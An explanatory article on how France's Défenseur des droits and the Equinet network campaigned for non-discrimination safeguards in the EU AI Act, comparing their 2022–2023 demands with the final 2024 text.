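# France's Défenseur des droits and algorithmic discrimination in the EU AI Act

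## Who is the Défenseur des droits, and why did it take a position on the AI Act?

The Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights) is France's national ombudsman and its equality body, the independent public institution that every EU state must have to assist victims of discrimination and promote equal treatment. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets conditions for selling and using artificial intelligence systems in the Union. In 2022 and 2023, while EU lawmakers were working on it, the Défenseur des droits and Equinet, the European Network of Equality Bodies, asked them to put non-discrimination at the centre of the text and to give equality bodies a part in enforcing it. Some of what they asked for is now law, but that alone does not show that they brought it about, because the European Commission's first draft, of April 2021, already contained part of it.

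### The institution and its mandate

The constitutional revision of 23 July 2008 created the office of Défenseur des droits in Article 71-1 of the Constitution. An organic law (a statute that fills in a constitutional provision) set out its missions and powers on 29 March 2011 (Senghor, 2014). The new body absorbed four older ones: the Mediator of the Republic (who dealt with complaints about public administration), the children's ombudsman, the police ethics commission and the anti-discrimination authority HALDE.

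The Défenseur des droits took over its equality mandate from HALDE, which existed from 2005 to 2011. France set up HALDE to comply with Directive 2000/43, the EU law against discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin. Article 13 of that directive requires each state to designate a body that helps victims pursue complaints, conducts independent surveys, and publishes reports and recommendations. Later directives require the same for sex discrimination. The organic law, in the text published by the Assemblée nationale, accordingly charges the Défenseur des droits with combating "direct or indirect" discrimination and promoting equality.

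Some feared in 2011 that discrimination would receive too little attention in so broad an institution. Claire Hédon, who headed it from 2020 to 2026, argued in an interview that the breadth helps (Hédon, Giraud and Tietze, *Defending rights and fighting discrimination in France*). A discriminatory identity check, for instance, is also a matter of police ethics, and one institution can now handle both. Even so, discrimination accounts for a small share of complaints. The Défenseur des droits' *Annual activity report 2022* (2023) counts 89,659 complaints that year, of which 6,545 concerned discrimination and 82,202 public services (a complaint can fall under several headings).

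In an individual case, the institution can demand documents, hold hearings and visit premises, but it cannot impose sanctions. Its main method is mediation. It can also submit observations to a court or publicly name an administration or company that ignores its recommendations. The legislature meant it to do more than process complaints, so it also advises Parliament on bills and publishes general reports. An opinion on a draft EU regulation is part of this broader work.

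President Emmanuel Macron appointed Hédon on 22 July 2020 for a non-renewable six-year term. She had trained as a lawyer, worked as a health journalist, and held posts in the anti-poverty organisation ATD Fourth World. The whole AI Act campaign took place during her term. The senator François-Noël Buffet succeeded her in July 2026, after parliamentarians approved his nomination by 43 votes to 39 despite strong opposition from civil society associations, according to *Le Parlement entérine la nomination du sénateur rhodanien François-Noël Buffet* (Margall, 2026).

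Equinet is a network of more than forty such national bodies across Europe. Their staff pool expertise in working groups and prepare joint reports and positions, which the network presents to the EU institutions. A national body can therefore address lawmakers both under its own name and through the network. The Défenseur des droits and Equinet began their exchange on algorithms before the AI Act was proposed. In June 2020 Equinet published a report on the role of equality bodies in regulating AI. It also presented on its website a declaration on algorithms that the Défenseur des droits had issued a few weeks earlier.

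### How a system that ignores origin can still discriminate

Discrimination is direct when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. French law lists 26 of these characteristics. An employer who rejects applicants because they are women, for example, discriminates directly. Discrimination is indirect when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Indirect discrimination does not require intent.

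Algorithmic discrimination is less favourable treatment or outcomes for a protected group that result from the design, data or use of an automated system. It can be direct, as when a programmer enters sex as a negative factor. More often it is indirect and arises through proxies, which are variables that are lawful in themselves but correlate with a protected characteristic. The data protection authority CNIL (2022) made this point about recruitment software, where place of residence can act as a proxy for ethnic origin. French law has protected place of residence itself since 2014, so the school an applicant attended is a clearer example of a lawful proxy.

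Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company, 200 of them from an ethnic minority and 800 from the majority. The company's software was trained on past hiring, in which graduates of certain schools did well. It invites 30% of the applicants from those schools to interview and 10% of everyone else. It has no data on origin, and it treats applicants from the same kind of school identically. But because schools are segregated, 50 of the 200 minority applicants attended a favoured school, compared with 640 of the 800 others.

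| | From favoured schools | From other schools | Invited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (200) | 50, of whom 15 invited | 150, of whom 15 invited | 30 | 15% |
| Majority (800) | 640, of whom 192 invited | 160, of whom 16 invited | 208 | 26% |

A minority applicant is a little over half as likely as a majority applicant to get an interview. Whether this is unlawful depends on the justification. The employer may have a defence if the school really predicts job performance and nothing less harmful would work as well, but a much weaker one if the software has merely copied an old hiring habit. Deleting the school from the data may not help, since a learning system can often reconstruct the same grouping from several other variables.

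The example is invented, but the Défenseur des droits had already encountered the same mechanism in practice. In January 2019 it issued a decision on Parcoursup, the national platform through which French school-leavers apply to higher education. Universities could rank applicants partly by the school they came from. Because housing and schooling around Paris are segregated, this risked indirect discrimination against young people of foreign origin. The dispute continued after Hédon's term, and in November 2026 Buffet called on the ministries to drop the school-of-origin criterion, as reported in LCP's *Parcoursup* (2026).

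### Why so few victims complain

Discrimination is under-reported even where no software is involved. Hédon attributes much of this to fear of reprisals and doubt that a complaint will achieve anything, more than to people not knowing their rights. With algorithms, victims also have no reason to suspect discrimination in the first place. A rejected applicant in the example sees only their own rejection. To see the gap between 15% and 26%, someone would need all 1,000 files and each applicant's origin, which French employers generally do not record. The employer may be unaware of the gap, and the software's designer may be unable or unwilling to explain the ranking.

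EU law eases the claimant's burden of proof. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. But those facts are hard to obtain. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything can count as one piece of evidence. An equality body with the power to demand documents is one way to obtain such evidence, provided the documents exist and somebody knows to ask for them.

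### The 2020 declaration and the 2021 report on biometrics

The Défenseur des droits first set out a general position on algorithms in May 2020, in partnership with the CNIL, after a two-day seminar with researchers, lawyers and developers. Jacques Toubon, Hédon's predecessor, was then in the last weeks of his term. The resulting declaration, *Algorithms* (2020), traces most discriminatory effects to data and proxies rather than to the deliberate use of forbidden criteria. Some data leave groups out. The declaration cites research by Joy Buolamwini in which facial analysis software erred on 1% of lighter-skinned men and 35% of darker-skinned women. Other data accurately record past discrimination, and a system trained on them repeats it. Predictive policing adds a feedback loop, since patrols sent to districts with many recorded offences will record more offences there, and those records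 feed the next prediction.

It made four recommendations:

- train the people who build, buy and use these systems in anti-discrimination law;
- fund European research on measuring and preventing bias, since most existing studies concerned systems in the United States;
- extend transparency duties to private as well as public algorithms, and let third parties see the criteria, because the recipient of a single decision cannot detect a pattern;
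- require an assessment of discriminatory effects before use, and monitoring afterwards on the model of side-effect reporting for medicines.

The declaration was less definite about what form regulation should take. It left open whether the Commission's suggestion of stricter rules for riskier uses was the right approach, and whether audits or accreditation would be enough to protect rights.

Under Hédon, the institution applied this analysis to biometric technologies in July 2021. The Défenseur des droits' *Biometrics* (2021) distinguishes authentication (checking that a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks), identification (finding a person in a crowd or database) and assessment (inferring emotions or personality from a face or voice, or sorting people by sex, age or ethnicity). Errors were the obvious problem, as 14 of 22 matches that human operators in London's Metropolitan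 Police had judged credible were wrong. The report was more critical of assessment tools because it also doubted their scientific basis. A hiring tool that scores facial movement may mark down a disabled candidate for differing from the people in its training data.

More accurate facial recognition would not be enough to prevent discrimination. In the institution's 2017 survey, 80% of young men perceived as black or Arab said that police had checked their identity in the previous five years, compared with 16% of other respondents. The report argues that even error-free facial recognition would automate this disparity if police concentrated its use in the neighbourhoods where they carry out most of these checks.

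The report also explains why data protection law, the CNIL's field, cannot replace discrimination law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not count sex among its specially protected categories of data. It gives biometric data that status only when someone uses them to identify an individual, so software that only rates a candidate's nervousness largely escapes the stricter rules. Proxies can also have the same effect as sensitive data without containing any. These gaps are probably the best reason for an equality body to want its own role in AI regulation rather than leave the subject to the privacy regulator.

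The report urged employers to give up unproven assessment methods and recommended extending France's ban on facial recognition in police drone footage to footage from body-worn and street cameras. A later reform sheet by the Défenseur des droits (2023) went further and asked for a statutory ban on all biometric assessment of emotions.

### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission published its proposal for an AI regulation before the biometrics report came out, and the report treated the proposal partly as a model. For example, it called for the outside audit planned for remote biometric identification to cover assessment and categorisation systems too. It was more critical of the proposed limits on police use of live facial recognition, which had many exceptions.

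The proposal was based on EU product-safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and machinery. The provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, would have to meet set requirements, document this and declare the product compliant. For most of the uses that concern equality bodies, the provider would check its own compliance. A national market surveillance authority could then inspect the system and order its correction or withdrawal. The deployer, such as an employer, who uses the system under its own authority, would have lighter duties, chiefly to follow the instructions and watch for problems.

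The draft imposed stricter obligations on riskier systems. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Its main requirements applied to high-risk systems, including those used in areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, access to benefits, policing and migration. It required only disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and left everything else largely unregulated. Among the duties for high-risk systems, the think tank Renaissance Numérique (2022) highlighted risk management, quality of training data, transparency towards users and human oversight. The article on data required providers to examine their datasets for possible bias, so the draft addressed discrimination from the start, as a matter of quality control.

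Draft Article 64, the forerunner of Article 77 in the final Act, let national bodies that enforce fundamental rights obtain any documentation the regulation required for the high-risk systems in Annex III, if they needed it for their mandate. If the documents were not enough to establish whether a breach had occurred, such a body could make a reasoned request for a technical test, which the market surveillance authority would organise with the body's close involvement. A recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) named equality bodies, although the article itself did not. In the recruitment example, a test might show the gap that no single applicant can see. The equality body would still depend on the market surveillance authority to run the test and to order any correction under the regulation.

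All this assumes that the body has a reason to investigate, but the draft gave the people affected no right to complain to a market surveillance authority. The rejected applicant could still go to court or to the Défenseur des droits under existing discrimination law, but would face the difficulties of proof already described. The draft also gave individuals no right to an explanation of a decision, and it did not require deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, although the 2020 declaration had asked for similar assessments.

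A Commission proposal becomes law only when the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt the same text. The Council settled its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023. Negotiators from both institutions and the Commission then held closed negotiations, known as a trilogue, and reached a political agreement in December 2023. Parliament approved the result in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The trade publication ActuIA summarised Hédon's 2022 opinion as a call to put fundamental rights at the heart of the new rules. The opinion came while both institutions could still change their positions, and the 2023 statements came shortly before or during the final negotiations.

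## What did the Défenseur des droits and Equinet ask for in 2022 and 2023?

The Défenseur des droits published eight general recommendations on the AI Act in June 2022. A year later, Equinet turned the main ones into amendments to specific articles. In November 2023, Europe's equality bodies and human rights institutions sent the negotiators a final list of seven demands, which omitted some of the 2022 ideas and added demands on police technology and foundation models.

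### Who wrote the 2022 opinion

The Défenseur des droits issued Equinet's *Pour une IA européenne protectrice et garante du principe de non-discrimination* (2022), in English "For a European AI that protects and guarantees the principle of non-discrimination". The cover gives only the year, but LégiSocial's *Intelligence artificielle et principe de non-discrimination* (2022), an article on an employment-law website, reproduces the press release and dates it to 21 June 2022.

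The press release presented the opinion as joint work with Equinet, and ActuIA described the recommendations as co-written. But the document is labelled an Equinet opinion and lists no author. It is essentially a French version of Equinet's *Regulating for European AI that Protects and Advances Equality*, a position paper by Milla Vidina of Equinet. The eight recommendations come in the same order, and nearly every paragraph has a counterpart in the paper.

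Equinet dates the English paper to July 2022, but its copyright line says 2021 and its introduction describes the Commission's proposal as forthcoming. Later passages criticise specific articles of the proposal, so Vidina probably began writing before it was published in April 2021 and updated the text afterwards.

It is less clear whose position the paper represents. Vidina worked from contributions by members of Equinet's group on artificial intelligence, but according to the imprint, the views belong to the author and do not necessarily reflect those of individual members. Equinet nevertheless announced on its website that the paper "reflects the position of equality bodies". The disclaimer hardly matters for the Défenseur des droits, which published the French text with its own press release. Its brochure of general recommendations, *Lutter contre les discriminations* (2024), also lists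 the opinion among the institution's own positions on the Act. The paper is weaker evidence of what the other 46 organisations then in the network wanted.

### Safeguards against discrimination

Five of the recommendations concern the duties of those who make and use AI systems. The first is that the Act should name non-discrimination as a leading objective. Equinet argued that AI systems work by sorting and excluding people, on a large scale and in ways that are hard to see. These systems can also group people by characteristics that the law doesn't protect. For example, software might mark down people who fill in forms late at night, and they would have difficulty getting protection under existing discrimination law.

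Equinet recommended compulsory equality impact assessments, before use and at regular intervals afterwards, for systems with evident risks of discrimination. Third parties would take part so that developers and deployers were not the only ones assessing their own systems. Two months earlier, the *Avis relatif à l’impact de l’intelligence artificielle sur les droits fondamentaux* (2022) from France's human rights commission, the CNCDH, had similarly treated an impact study as a necessary first step.

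Equinet went further in its sixth recommendation, asking lawmakers to set different levels of supervision, redress and sanctions only after such assessments had established how risky a system was. This would have reversed the Commission's method, in which the law itself lists the high-risk uses. A company selling recruitment software could read in Annex III that the main obligations applied to it. Under Equinet's method, somebody would first have to assess the software, and presumably every other AI system, including spam filters. That is hard to reconcile with limiting assessments to systems with evident risks, and Equinet did not explain how to do both.

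Equinet also proposed "equality duties", meaning enforceable obligations to promote equality and prevent discrimination rather than merely refrain from it. An employer under such a duty would have to check whether minority and majority applicants get interviews at different rates, even if no one had complained. Equinet based the idea on Articles 8 and 10 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. Those articles bind the Union when it makes policy, so they gave lawmakers a reason to create equality duties but did not impose any on companies.

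The remaining safeguard was a definition of harm based on fundamental rights. It would cover immaterial and collective damage, and affected groups would help assess risk.

### Redress and a role for equality bodies

Equinet considered the lack of a complaints procedure in the Commission's draft especially serious, because victims' lack of access to justice was already the central difficulty with algorithmic discrimination. It asked for individual and collective redress for harm caused by any AI system, whatever its risk category. It also asked for people to have a right not to be subject to systems that broke the Act, and a right to an understandable explanation of decisions involving AI.

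Equality bodies and public-interest organisations would also be able to complain, and the authority would have to investigate their complaints. Equinet also asked that the new national authorities be required to consult equality bodies whenever enforcement involved discrimination, because market surveillance authorities know how to check products, while equality bodies handle complaints and litigation about unequal treatment.

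Equinet considered the draft's powers to obtain documents and request technical tests insufficient because the draft did not divide responsibilities among the authorities. A data protection authority, an equality body and a market surveillance authority could all investigate the same recruitment tool, or each leave it to the others. The last recommendation was therefore a permanent, adequately funded national framework for cooperation, with equality bodies as members.

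### Where the French text differs from the English

Most of the differences between the English and French texts look like translation choices, but several change the meaning. The English text refers to "equality", while the French usually refers to "the principle of non-discrimination", which is narrower. Equinet wanted "those impacted by AI systems" to take part in impact assessments, but the French text refers to "protected groups". That wording would exclude groups the law does not protect, such as people who fill in forms late at night, although the opinion argues that algorithms can disadvantage them.

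The French text also names the wrong authorities for complaints. In the English paper, equality bodies complain to "national supervisory authorities", which the French translates as *autorités notifiantes*. In the Commission's draft, notifying authorities approve and monitor the organisations that certify AI systems, but do not investigate systems already in use. The duty on developers and deployers to monitor their systems is also weaker in the French, where they "could" commit themselves to doing so.

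### Two premises that do not hold as written

Equinet supported its call for a new definition of harm by wrongly asserting that the draft classified systems as high-risk "exclusively" on the basis of product-safety law. The high-risk category did include AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation, such as machinery and medical devices, but it also included the uses listed in Annex III, which the Commission had chosen largely for their effect on people's rights. Article 7, which Equinet criticised, also allowed the Commission to add uses to that list because of their adverse impact on fundamental rights.

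Equinet's own later position is hard to reconcile with the 2022 claim. In November 2023, Equinet and ENNHRI's *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards* urged negotiators to "revert to European Commission approach" on classification. A narrower version of the objection still holds, because once a system counted as high-risk, the draft applied much the same product-style requirements to a surgical robot and to software that ranks job applicants.

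The second doubtful premise is that Article 35(3)(a) of the GDPR already requires an impact assessment for all machine-learning systems. Equinet argued that an AI Act without one would therefore be inconsistent. But the provision covers only a "systematic and extensive evaluation of personal aspects" of people, by automated means, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It doesn't cover machine-learning software that looks for cracks in machine parts, for example, because that software doesn't evaluate people. Other parts of Article 35 require assessments for further kinds of high-risk processing, but only when personal data is involved.

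This error weakens the argument less than the first. Equality bodies worry most about systems that rank job applicants or flag benefit claimants, and these would often fall under Article 35(3)(a). The employer or agency using the system would normally have to carry out the GDPR assessment, while the draft AI Act put most duties on the provider. So there was a gap between the two laws, though not for all machine learning.

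### July 2023: from principles to amendments

By the summer of 2023 the Council and Parliament had each adopted a position, so general principles were no longer much use. Equinet's *Ensuring European AI that Protects and Promotes Equality for All* set the two texts side by side and added a third column with Equinet's proposed wording. Where Parliament's wording was already suitable, Equinet asked the negotiators to keep it.

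One group of amendments concerned access to documents under Article 64. Equinet wanted equality bodies to receive them "in accessible language and format", because the volume and technical complexity of the files could stop an equality body as effectively as a refusal to hand them over. It also wanted the bodies to be able to request a technical test of the system when the documents were unclear, not only when they were incomplete. Finally, Equinet wanted to remove a phrase restricting access to the "limits of their jurisdiction". Some states had never given their equality bodies the power to demand information, and Equinet feared that the phrase would leave people in those countries with less protection.

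Another amendment was meant to let equality bodies complain to the supervisory authority without an identified victim. Under Parliament's Article 68a, only people who believed that a system relating to them broke the Act could complain, alone or in groups. Equinet objected that victims of algorithmic discrimination often do not know they are victims. In the invented recruitment example, an equality body that suspected the software could complain before any rejected applicant came forward. The proposed paragraph, however, did not mention the absence of a victim. It allowed complaints from organisations with a "legitimate interest", including equality bodies, and left the criteria to national law.

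Equinet's summary and its amendment also differ on the duty to consult. In the summary, Equinet called for an "obligation to consult" equality bodies on discrimination complaints. The amendment would have required the supervisory authority to "inform and cooperate, as appropriate", which leaves the authority considerable discretion. Equinet wanted to prevent two enforcement systems from reaching contradictory conclusions about the same software. It pointed out that more than thirty equality bodies already decided cases and issued sanctions. That argument applies less well to France, where the Défenseur des droits cannot impose sanctions.

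On the burden of proof, Equinet supported Parliament's wording, which would have given people the right to know when they were dealing with an AI system and to obtain an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system. These rights would not have changed the rule on the burden of proof, but they would have made it easier for a claimant to establish the initial facts. A rejected applicant might learn that software had ranked the applications and that the choice of school counted heavily. The explanation would probably not reveal the gap in interview rates, so the equality body's access to documents and tests would still matter.

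Equinet gave reasons for several other changes:

- Supervisory authorities should train their staff on discrimination with help from equality bodies, which already trained employers and public services, so the transfer of knowledge would be cheap.
- Those authorities should "cooperate" with bodies protecting fundamental rights, and not merely "coordinate" with them, because AI systems cut across the fields of several regulators.
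- The preamble should protect the independence of equality bodies and refer to two proposed directives on their standards and resources, since algorithmic cases need technical staff.
- Deployers should carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Parliament's Article 29a, because discrimination depends on how somebody uses a system.

Parliament's version of Article 65 contained the most far-reaching power. As Equinet read it, equality bodies themselves could have required the correction, withdrawal or recall of a system that created a risk of discrimination. The Commission's draft had left such orders to the market surveillance authority.

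Equinet had dropped, or at least stopped pressing for, some of its 2022 demands. The amendments contained no general equality duties and no longer made risk categories depend on prior assessments. Equinet now backed an assessment by the deployer, with input from equality bodies, instead of an equality assessment involving third parties. These changes were probably realistic, since the negotiators were choosing between two existing texts, neither of which was based on the 2022 model.

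The Défenseur des droits took up these positions in a second opinion in September 2023. According to its 2024 brochure, it promoted three principles: easier recourse through equality bodies, consistent enforcement through full cooperation between authorities, and better means for affected people to claim protection.

### November 2023: seven demands to the negotiators

For the last weeks of the trilogue, Equinet joined forces with ENNHRI, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, whose French member is the CNCDH. On 20 November 2023 the two networks issued a joint statement on behalf of more than sixty national authorities. Equinet and ENNHRI made seven demands:

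1. Treat every use on the Commission's list as high-risk. Negotiators were discussing an additional test, which providers would have applied to their own systems. The networks argued that providers lacked the expertise and would have an incentive to play down the risks.
2. Make national supervisory authorities and the planned European AI Office cooperate with equality bodies and human rights institutions, and give these bodies resources and access to the AI Office's technical documents.
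3. Let individuals and organisations complain to both levels of authority, and let equality bodies do so without an identified victim. The compromise under discussion confined collective redress to consumer law, which the networks considered too narrow for discrimination.
4. Require independent vetting and measures to reduce risks for all foundation models, not only the most powerful.
5. Require impact assessments from public and private deployers, and repeat them while the system is in use.
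6. Ban biometric categorisation, emotion recognition and live biometric surveillance in public places, without the exceptions that negotiators were considering.
7. Ban predictive policing separately, for administrative as well as criminal offences.

The demand on impact assessments was a response to a proposal to exempt private companies and rely instead on a planned directive on corporate due diligence. The networks objected that the directive would require less information and create two levels of protection, although private companies were a major source of AI discrimination. They also compared AI with ordinary products, which have injured people even when manufacturers had identified the dangers during development. A provider cannot foresee every setting in which a deployer will use its system.

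The networks argued for a separate ban on predictive policing because they thought adding it to the ban on social scoring would cover only decisions based on an automated prediction alone, not those an officer had reviewed. Officers tend to trust the predictions they review, which is known as automation bias, so human review might leave the over-policing of certain groups unchanged.

The 2022 opinion included neither ban, although the Défenseur des droits had criticised biometric technologies in its 2021 report, which the joint statement links to. The networks also cited two studies by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency on biometric identification.

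Foundation models were a newer subject for both networks. These are large models, trained on vast amounts of data, that other companies can adapt for many purposes. The 2022 opinion, published five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, did not discuss them. The law's list of high-risk uses fits such models poorly because a single model may be used in recruitment software, a school and a benefits office. The networks wanted the independent testers to have expertise in equality and fundamental rights, and to hear from affected people and civil society. They referred to the "proven systemic harm" of foundation models but cited no evidence for it, so this demand was less well supported than the one on biometrics.

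### The four French points

The Défenseur des droits and the CNCDH then issued an announcement in French that picked out four points. The consumer association Indecosa reproduced it on 5 December 2023 as *Defenseur des droits et Intelligence Artificielle*. The announcement may be earlier, since the Défenseur des droits dates the joint position to November.

The two institutions asked for bans on the biometric systems and on predictive policing, rights to individual and collective redress, Parliament's version of the impact assessments, and strong independent control of foundation models. They did not highlight the classification of high-risk systems or cooperation with equality bodies, which had been central to the 2022 opinion. Both demands remained in the joint statement, so the institutions were choosing what to stress to a French audience, not changing their policy.

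The French announcement also expressed stronger concern about foundation models than the joint statement did. The two networks had welcomed a plan for closer scrutiny of these models and wanted to extend it. The Défenseur des droits and the CNCDH warned that the latest negotiations pointed towards codes of conduct and self-regulation, with no immediate sanction for violations. France, Germany and Italy had proposed such an arrangement in a joint paper in mid-November, so the two French institutions were opposing their own government.

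## How much of what they asked for is in the Act adopted in 2024?

The Act adopted in 2024, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, fully meets two of the eighteen demands in the table below, partly meets eight and leaves out the other eight. Dividing the demands differently would change these totals slightly. Equality bodies gained access to information and a right to be involved, but market surveillance authorities kept the power to order corrections.

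| Demand | Draft article | Final article | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination as a leading objective | 1 | 1, recital 27 | Partly met: Article 1 names fundamental rights in general |
| Enforceable equality duties | none | none | Not met |
| Risk levels that depend on a prior equality assessment | 6, 7 | 6, 7 | Not met |
| High-risk status for every listed use | 6 | 6(3) | Not met |
| Impact assessments by public and private deployers | 29a | 27 | Partly met: most private deployers escape |
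| Documents in a form equality bodies can use | 64(3) | 77(1) | Met |
| Access without the "limits of their jurisdiction" | 64(3) | 77(1) | Not met |
| Duty to inform and cooperate with equality bodies about risks | 65(2) | 79(2) | Met |
| Power for equality bodies to order corrections | 65(2) | none | Not met |
| Complaints, even without an identified victim | 63(7d), 68a | 85 | Partly met: no duty to investigate each one |
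| Court action against an inactive authority | 68b | none | Not met |
| Explanation of decisions | 68c | 86 | Partly met: high-risk systems only |
| Collective redress beyond consumer law | 68d | 110 | Not met |
| Permanent national cooperation between authorities | 63(7) | 74(10) | Partly met: states must "facilitate" coordination |
| Bans on biometric surveillance and sorting | 5 | 5(1)(e) to (h) | Partly met |
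| Ban on predictive policing | 5 | 5(1)(d) | Partly met |
| Independent control of all foundation models | 28b | 53, 55 | Partly met |
| Complaints to the AI Office, and its cooperation with equality bodies | none | none | Not met |

### Documents and corrections

Article 77 keeps the two powers in the Commission's draft Article 64, which are to access documentation on Annex III systems and to request a technical test. For recruitment software, the documentation includes the provider's technical file, which must describe how the provider measured potentially discriminatory impacts. Equinet wanted the article to mention unclear documents as a ground for a test, but the negotiators kept the Commission's wording.

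The Act also keeps the phrase "within the limits of their jurisdiction", which Equinet feared would leave some equality bodies without access. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025), in *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, suggest that the Council added a reference to non-discrimination because EU directives had given equality bodies no investigative powers. If so, Article 77 itself gives them the power they lacked, and the phrase may matter less than Equinet expected.

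Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler mainly criticise the reach of the power, which does not extend to general-purpose models or to AI in products such as medical devices. They warn that the new powers could remain hypothetical because providers must report problems to market surveillance authorities but not to equality bodies.

Two other articles reduce that risk. Article 73(7) requires a market surveillance authority that learns of a serious incident involving fundamental rights to inform the bodies covered by Article 77. Article 79(2) requires it to "inform and fully cooperate" with them when it identifies a risk to those rights. But in both cases, the equality body learns of the problem only after the market surveillance authority does.

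Equality bodies came close to gaining a stronger role. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating paper of 25 September, sets the three institutions' versions beside a draft compromise. In Parliament's version, either the supervisory authority "or, where relevant," a rights body could find that a system broke the rules, which Equinet read as a power to order corrections. In the compromise, the authority makes the finding, "in cooperation with" the rights body where applicable. Negotiators had provisionally agreed on the compromise wording two months before the joint statement of November 2023, which no longer asked for the power to order corrections.

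Article 82 may prove more useful to equality bodies than the debate suggested. It allows a market surveillance authority to order measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but endangers fundamental rights, and the authority must consult the relevant rights body first. Recruitment software, for example, can meet every technical requirement and still put minority applicants at a disadvantage.

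### Complaints and explanations

Under Article 85, "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to a market surveillance authority. An equality body can therefore complain without an identified victim, as Equinet had asked in July 2023. The wording, however, came from the Council's position of December 2022. Equinet's comparison table omitted this wording, which was in the Council's Article 63. It instead set Parliament's article on complaints beside a Council article on testing facilities, because both were numbered 68a.

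The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but it does not have to investigate each one or report back. Parliament had wanted it to tell complainants about progress and the outcome, and had proposed a right to go to court if the authority did not handle a complaint or gave no news of it within three months. The compromise column of the September paper is blank beside that right, and the final Act does not contain it.

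Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III and the decision significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The September compromise also included the input data in this explanation, but the final text does not. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when such a system is used to make or assist decisions about them. Neither provision would normally reveal a gap in interview rates between groups.

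The Act provides for collective redress only through consumer law. Article 110 brings the Act under the directive on representative actions for consumers, which could help borrowers but would not normally help job applicants.

### Which systems and deployers escape

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider makes that judgement itself, on any of four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and an authority can reclassify it.

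Equinet and ENNHRI had cited an opinion of Parliament's Legal Service against this exemption, without success. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, warns that it could exclude a large range of systems and that providers could misuse it. Article 6(3) limits the danger by providing that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's performance at work, so software that ranks job applicants should not qualify for the exemption, although a tool that only converts CVs into a common format might.

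The exemption can also deny equality bodies access to documentation, because Article 77 covers only high-risk systems. If a provider wrongly exempts its product, these bodies cannot obtain the documentation until an authority corrects the classification.

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from three groups of deployers:

- public bodies;
- private companies that provide public services;
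- companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

This article therefore does not require private employers or temporary work agencies that screen applicants with AI to assess their software. An equality body investigating the invented company in the recruitment example would have no such assessment to request.

The assessment duty was a compromise between Parliament and the governments. In *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a negotiating paper of 10 July 2023, the presidency of the Council of the European Union noted that the Council's position contained no such duty. It offered to accept one for public-sector users only, and to drop the six-week consultation that Parliament wanted or make it voluntary. The final article covers more private companies than that offer did, but consultation became a suggestion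 in recital 96. Deployers must update an assessment when they consider it out of date, which falls short of the regular reassessment that Equinet had requested.

No article creates a general equality duty. Article 10 comes closest, since it requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to prevent or reduce them before anyone complains. Providers may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But the duty falls on the provider, whereas Equinet wanted employers to be required to prevent discrimination too.

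### Biometrics, policing and general-purpose models

The Act bans several biometric practices, most of them with exceptions. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places unless they are searching for certain victims or missing persons, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or looking for suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, they normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. Equinet and ENNHRI had asked for a ban without exceptions. Xenidis notes that critics regard the leeway given to the police as a significant loophole.

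Using AI to infer emotions is illegal only in workplaces and education, and even there the Act allows it for medical or safety reasons. The ban probably covers the hiring tools that the Défenseur des droits criticised in 2021, but a shop or a border authority could still use software that infers emotions. Biometric categorisation is illegal when it infers race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include sex, age or disability.

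The Act bans predictive policing separately from social scoring, as the two networks had wanted, but the ban is narrow. It prohibits predictions that a person will commit a crime when they are "based solely" on profiling or personality traits. It does not cover administrative offences or predictions about places, so the policing feedback loop described in the 2020 declaration falls outside it.

The outcome on foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models, was better than the Défenseur des droits and the CNCDH had feared in late 2023. All providers have binding duties, mainly on documentation, copyright and a summary of training data, and the Commission can fine them. But only providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate and reduce risks to society. The Act presumes that a model may belong in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.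 Providers can test these models themselves, so the Act does not require the independent vetting that the networks wanted. Companies that build on such a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, but the Act gives equality bodies and affected people no equivalent right.

### Two phrases from Equinet's draft

Article 77(1) is the best evidence that the campaign changed the law. In July 2023, Equinet proposed two changes to the draft version, Article 64(3), and both are in the final text.

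| Version | Form of the documents | When a body may have them |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, Council and Parliament | not mentioned | when necessary for "the fulfilment of the competences under their mandate" |
| Equinet, July 2023 | "in accessible language and format" | when necessary for "effectively fulfilling their mandate" |
| Draft compromise, September 2023 | the same as Equinet's | the same as Equinet's |
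| Final Act | the same | the same, with "mandates" in the plural |

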